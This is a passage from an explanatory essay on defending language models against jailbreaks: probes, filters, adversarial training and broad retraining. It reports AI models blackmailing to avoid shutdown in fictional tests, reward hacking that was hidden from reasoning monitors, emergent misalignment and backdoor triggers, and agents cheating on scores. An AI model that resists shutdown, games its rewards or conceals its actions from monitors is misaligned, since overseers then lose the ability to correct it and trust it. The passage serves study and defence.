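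The probes' results on methods they saw in training may overstate how good they are. Success rates varied widely between methods, with a median of 4% and a maximum of 40% for one Llama model. A probe could therefore do fairly well by recognising which method an attempt used, without detecting why it worked. That would also explain the poor results on methods left out of training, whose success rates the probe could not learn.

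These results may not conflict with the common direction that Yu and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yu and colleagues compared successful attacks with the original requests and found that the attacks had a similar end result. Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. Attacks could cause the same loss of refusal in many different ways, and a probe trained on some of these might not detect the others. Still, if a low level of one refusal feature reliably marked success, even a simple probe should have found it and transferred well. The simple probes mostly didn't transfer well, which is evidence against the simplest kind of universal signal. Kirch and colleagues accept that a more complicated one could exist.

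Simple signals have been better at detecting attacks than at predicting whether they will succeed. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) used the trend in a model's uncertainty, measured about two thirds of the way through the network, with no training on jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, one measure of this trend separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an average score of 0.94 (guessing scores 0.5). The trend went down in Llama and Qwen models but up in Gemma, so the detection rule has to be adjusted for each model family.

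Scores like this depend on which harmless prompts the attacks are compared with. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A standard probe scored 0.99 in the usual test. The score fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a clean copy of the same conversation, because the probe had partly learned what sort of conversation tends to contain attacks.

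How hard a new attack is to detect also depends on what is new about it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tests a jailbreak detector on unseen harmful goals, which are easier to recognise than an unfamiliar method. Attacks adapted to the detector are harder still. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe's description of harmful prompts was accurate enough to block 89 of 100 plain ones, but the probe blocked none of 300 prompts produced by an adaptive attack.

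### What changes with size?

Arditi and colleagues' results cover the widest range of sizes. On a standard set of harmful requests, without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers at these rates:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7, 14 and 72 billion parameters) | 75% | 75% | 79% |
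| Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) | 80% | 61% | 63% |

There is no consistent trend. Using Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, lowered the rates in that family to 23%, 7% and 4%. Changing the system prompt therefore made more difference than a tenfold increase in size.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, which could mean that refusal becomes more fragmented. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that larger models have more room for separate directions. The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 dimensions to hold them, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models much larger than the three they studied, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

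Among current commercial models, differences between developers are much clearer than any effect of size. A newer model from the same developer doesn't necessarily have fewer weaknesses. The expert's variants included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This fits the earlier finding that size alone doesn't reliably protect language models from attack.

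A direct test would be to run the same primitives on every size of one model family, with the same safety training, and record which combinations succeed. If Wei and colleagues are right, the larger models should resist some of the simpler role play but be vulnerable to more of the attacks that take skill to understand. The number of working combinations could then keep growing even if the list of primitives stayed short.

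## When do targeted fixes work, and when is broad retraining needed?

When a developer learns how a model fails, the narrowest response is a filter that stops known bad inputs before the model answers them. The developer can also train the model further on similar cases, train it on many combinations of known techniques, or change its training in general. Filters and training on similar cases are *targeted fixes*, or patches, because they start from particular known failures. *Broad retraining* is training meant to improve behaviour in general.

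### What fifty fixes achieve

The long-tail account of skills gives a rough idea of how much patching can do. If the error left after n skills is proportional to n^−α, then fixing the m most common missing skills removes

1 − (n / (n + m))^α

of it. With α = 1, 50 fixes remove a third of the remaining error of a model that has learned 100 skills. For a model that has learned 10,000, the same number of fixes removes about 0.5%.

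The gap in absolute numbers is much wider, because the stronger model makes only a hundredth as many errors before the fixes. In 100 million requests, the 50 fixes would prevent about 200,000 of the weaker model's failures and about 30 of the stronger model's.

Both estimates of α from real language models are well below 1, which makes patching look worse still.

| α | Error removed by 50 fixes, n = 100 | The same, n = 10,000 |
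|---|---|---|
| 1 (illustration) | 33% | 0.5% |
| 0.24 (group sizes) | 9% | 0.12% |
| 0.083 (loss curve) | 3% | 0.04% |

All this assumes that each fix supplies one missing skill. If each of the 50 fixes supplied 100 of the stronger model's most common missing skills, they would again remove a third of its error (with α = 1). A fix does even better if it repairs a cause of failures throughout the tail. For example, if a tenth of the missing skills, common and rare alike, depend on keeping track of negation, training that repairs negation would remove about a tenth of the remaining error, however many skills the model already has. Whether a strong model is worth patching therefore depends almost entirely on how many missing skills each patch supplies.

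### Filters and false alarms

A filter also does harm when it blocks a harmless request. If a wrongful refusal is as bad as a failure, each of the 50 fixes for the weaker model does more harm than good once it blocks more than about one harmless request in 25,000. For the stronger model the limit is about one in 165 million, and it is hard to imagine a filter on ordinary text being that precise.

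Filters make more sense for jailbreaks. Attackers repeat a technique that works, so it can cause far more failures than its share of ordinary requests would suggest, and a harmful answer may do much more damage than a refusal. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer can do after seeing one example of each attack strategy. The six strategies included requests written in cipher, requests hidden inside a half-finished table or program, and long prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour.

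The method depends on the attack having a short description. A language model reads an example of the attack, summarises its strategy, and writes imitations of it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues used these imitations, together with harmless prompts, to build five defences for three chat models. The best one further trained a separate classifier that checks each prompt before the chat model answers it. This cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% for the strategies it was trained on and by 93.6% for unseen variants of them. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average against this defence, compared with about 1.3% with them.

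Another of the five defences was a list of text patterns written by a language model, which is about as close as a filter gets to a short explicit rule. Given one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but it did considerably worse on the variants. The classifier's rule is much longer and unreadable, but it covered more of the variants that attackers might try next.

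The variants closely resembled the originals. For example, the classifier was given attacks in a Caesar cipher or in numerical character codes and then had to recognise Morse code. The result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a wholly new technique. Even for variants, a low success rate may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, a 93.6% reduction leaves a success rate of 3.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would then have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

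The increase in wrongful refusals appears small. All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system did, and the best one added the fewest. But Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts that also supplied the harmless training examples, and they acknowledge that the overlap probably helped. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so the test included few of the borderline requests that a jailbreak filter is most likely to block by mistake, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases.

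### More training on similar cases

A filter leaves the model unchanged, while further training on cases like the known failures changes what it has learned. But the model may learn something other than what the developer intended.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed how this happens in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a study of shortcuts in image classifiers. In one of their datasets, the classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. Most city cars appear on city streets next to objects such as fire hydrants, and most country cars appear in the countryside next to animals such as cows. The background and the object each match the correct answer in 95% of the training pictures.

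Suppose a developer notices that the classifier relies on the background and adds pictures with the backgrounds swapped. The background no longer helps, but the object still matches the correct label 95% of the time, so training keeps rewarding reliance on it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that methods designed to remove one shortcut often increased reliance on another. The problem also occurs in ordinary data. Many of ImageNet's carton pictures carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and nearly every modern classifier the team tested had learned to associate the watermark with cartons.

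They did find a way to reduce several shortcuts at once, by training a separate final layer for each and combining the layers. The developer must know about every shortcut and be able to alter it in the training pictures. If the developer misses one, the classifier may end up relying on it more.

In Go, the failure could be described well, but training still didn't remove it. Earlier work had found that KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, loses to a *cyclic attack*. The attacker lets the program build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The program doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions that people had constructed to show the attack, many rounds of training against newly trained attackers,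 and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program.

Most of the successful new attacks were also cyclic. A person would describe the old and new attacks in the same words, but the defended programs had evidently learned something narrower. So even when people can describe a failure briefly, a model trained on examples of it may not generalise to everything the description covers. Go should also be a favourable case for targeted fixes, because the rules are fixed and the programs are superhuman. Howe and colleagues' results for language models are similarly discouraging, since attackers gain when both sides double their computation. Larger models did, however, learn more from each round of adversarial training.

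### Training on combinations

Training can generalize further when its examples vary in the ways an attacker would vary them. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* builds a dictionary of 397 jailbreak skills and uses it to create such examples. Its method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, rewrites harmful requests with several skills at once, for example by asking for the answer as executable code and adding a story that gives the user authority. The model then trains on these combinations instead of on copies of known attacks.

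Even 10,000 examples could cover at most an eighth of the 78,606 pairs of skills and a thousandth of the 10 million triples, so the method works only if the model learns something about each skill that carries over to new combinations.

Training on combinations of attack skills apparently helps against new attacks, at least to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B trained this way gave fewer harmful answers to attacks left out of the training, including attacks spread over several messages, without refusing many more harmless requests. Dabas and colleagues report that covering more skills helped in a way that just adding data did not. They also report that training on simple combinations was not enough against elaborate attacks, which required examples that combined more skills.

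The trained Llama model resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini, a much more capable reasoning model from OpenAI. This comparison may overstate how much the training helped. A small model can fail to give a harmful answer because it doesn't understand a complicated prompt or doesn't know the answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with encoded requests.

The Go defences show how an attacker who can train against the finished model could still find whatever the combinations missed. Attacks taken from published papers don't test for this.

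### Fixes that hide the failure

A fix can also make a failure less visible without stopping it. Google found evidence of this in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes.

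According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a page of comments on LessWrong, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

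If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Its use of hacking-related words fell much further, so it was probably also writing less about the hacks it still mentioned. Someone monitoring the run by searching for those words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

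In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The penalty also damaged the evidence needed to find a better fix. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could have caught almost nine in ten hacks before the penalty, but fewer than two in three after it. Such monitoring may be getting harder anyway. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

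### Teaching the reasons

The clearest comparison of narrow and broad training comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models at the time, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model still took the harmful option, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime).

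| Training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The first set of near-copies contained about 10,000 transcripts, and in every one the model declined an opportunity very similar to those in the tests. These transcripts changed surprisingly little, but ones in which the model also explained its values worked much better.

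In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model what to do, so the model never has to choose an action itself. These conversations are much less like the tests, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on them also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies hadn't improved the results of such audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this a danger in itself, because the tests stop detecting a problem that remains.

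The quality of the answers also mattered. In the rewriting step, Claude revised each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, training on the advice data reduced harmful choices only to 19%, a worse result than training on the simplest near-copies. A developer who replaces narrow examples with varied but mediocre ones may therefore gain nothing.

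Other training that had little to do with blackmail helped too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added descriptions of software tools the model didn't need to ordinary training conversations and made the standing instructions more varied. Scores on the tests improved faster, although the users' requests hadn't changed.

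That last change followed from a diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues think the failures came mainly from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, while the tests used the model as an agent. They suggest that in situations the training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. "Safety training without tools" is a short description of a cause, and it was useful even though nobody could list the failures it would produce, because it showed which part of the general training to change.

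They still recommend direct training for some narrow problems, such as weakness to a specific jailbreak. The choice depends on whether the failure is the whole problem or a symptom of a larger one, and one can't tell which from the failure alone. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

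### How far does broad training reach?

Broad training doesn't always have broad effects. Lindsey, writing for the same company seven months later, judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In a small example from *Teaching Claude Why*, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

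A model's earlier training may determine how far the effects of later training spread. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models generalised from those examples to different values. Developers therefore may not be able to judge how far a fix will spread from its examples alone.

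Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how broadly fixes for ten failures work, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and read one another's results. Each attempt took about half an hour on one processor, and the agents worked for up to two days.

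The researchers designed the score to prevent narrow fixes. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they computed how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

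For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the modified models did better than the originals in almost all of the open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A targeted fix can therefore generalise, provided that it is guided by several different measurements of the failure.

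The agents also outscored 28 experienced researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say the comparison was uneven, because the researchers submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

These fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, since the test could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. Some cases shared the same original model, so they were not fully independent, but a real loss still seems likely.

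Repairing one failure can also worsen another. For a more realistic test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair the ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit itself, so this score is weaker evidence of general improvement than the earlier results.

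The approach requires a measurement of each failure, so it can't fix failures that nobody has noticed or that are too rare for a benchmark to measure. The measurements can also mislead. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that trained the same model again in the hope of scoring higher by chance, though none of these attempts produced a reported method. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes similar work at Arcadia Impact, found that the scores agents optimise often don't reflect the purpose of the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research automated in this way could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

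### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes has unintended effects far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AIs should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were harmful.

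This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' result, where training on thousands of examples of good behaviour hardly improved behaviour even on similar tests. A model may generalise from what the examples imply about the character it is playing. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but had the user request it for a computer-security class, the model did not become broadly harmful. Secretly giving someone dangerous code implies bad intentions, but almost any character might decline to commit blackmail, including one who merely saw no reason to do it. Adding the model's reasons to the examples removes this ambiguity, which may be why it helped so much in the Claude experiments.

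*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the harmful behaviour. It also found a feature inside the model, associated with morally dubious characters, whose activity largely controlled that behaviour, so a wide variety of harmful answers had a compact cause.

A good score after such a repair doesn't prove that the cause is gone. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with that phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed it.

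### Choosing a response

Fixing failures one kind at a time helps more when the same kinds recur often. The Good–Turing method estimates the share of upcoming failures that will be of kinds nobody has seen. If that share is 15%, perfect fixes for every known kind can prevent at most 85% of upcoming failures. In the long-tail model with α = 1 and 400 failures collected, the maximum is about 56% for a model with 100 skills and about 1% for one with 10,000. A high estimate of the unseen share therefore favours broad retraining, or a search for causes that the different kinds share.

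When a known rule covers most failures, its precision limits how the developer can use it. For example, refusing every input that matches the first section's 40% rule would prevent 400 errors but deny users 600 correct answers. Sending those inputs to a person, or to a slower and more reliable model, might be worth the expense.

Side effects are easier to measure for a filter than for training. Developers can run a filter on a large sample of harmless prompts, count the refusals, and switch it off if it causes trouble. Further training can change behaviour anywhere, as the insecure-code experiment shows, so even a narrow training fix needs a broad set of tests afterwards. If each training fix requires the full set, developers can do less testing by using filters for urgent problems and saving the rest for the next general retraining. At least some of the tests should have nothing in common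 with the training data, because training on near-copies of a test makes its score uninformative.

Patching also starts only after something has gone wrong. Suppose attackers discover three new techniques a month and use each one successfully 200 times before the developer blocks it. The model then gives 600 harmful answers a month, even if every fix is perfect and permanent. Faster detection reduces that number, and so does broad training that makes new techniques less likely to work the first time.

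Whether 600 is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits failures that do little harm individually, or attacks that require a long series of exchanges, since both give the developer time to react. They warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could do great damage. Broad training isn't enough there either, because the trained model might still make the harmful choice, say, 1% of the time. For actions that nobody can undo, the developer also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, such as requiring a person to approve the action before it takes effect.
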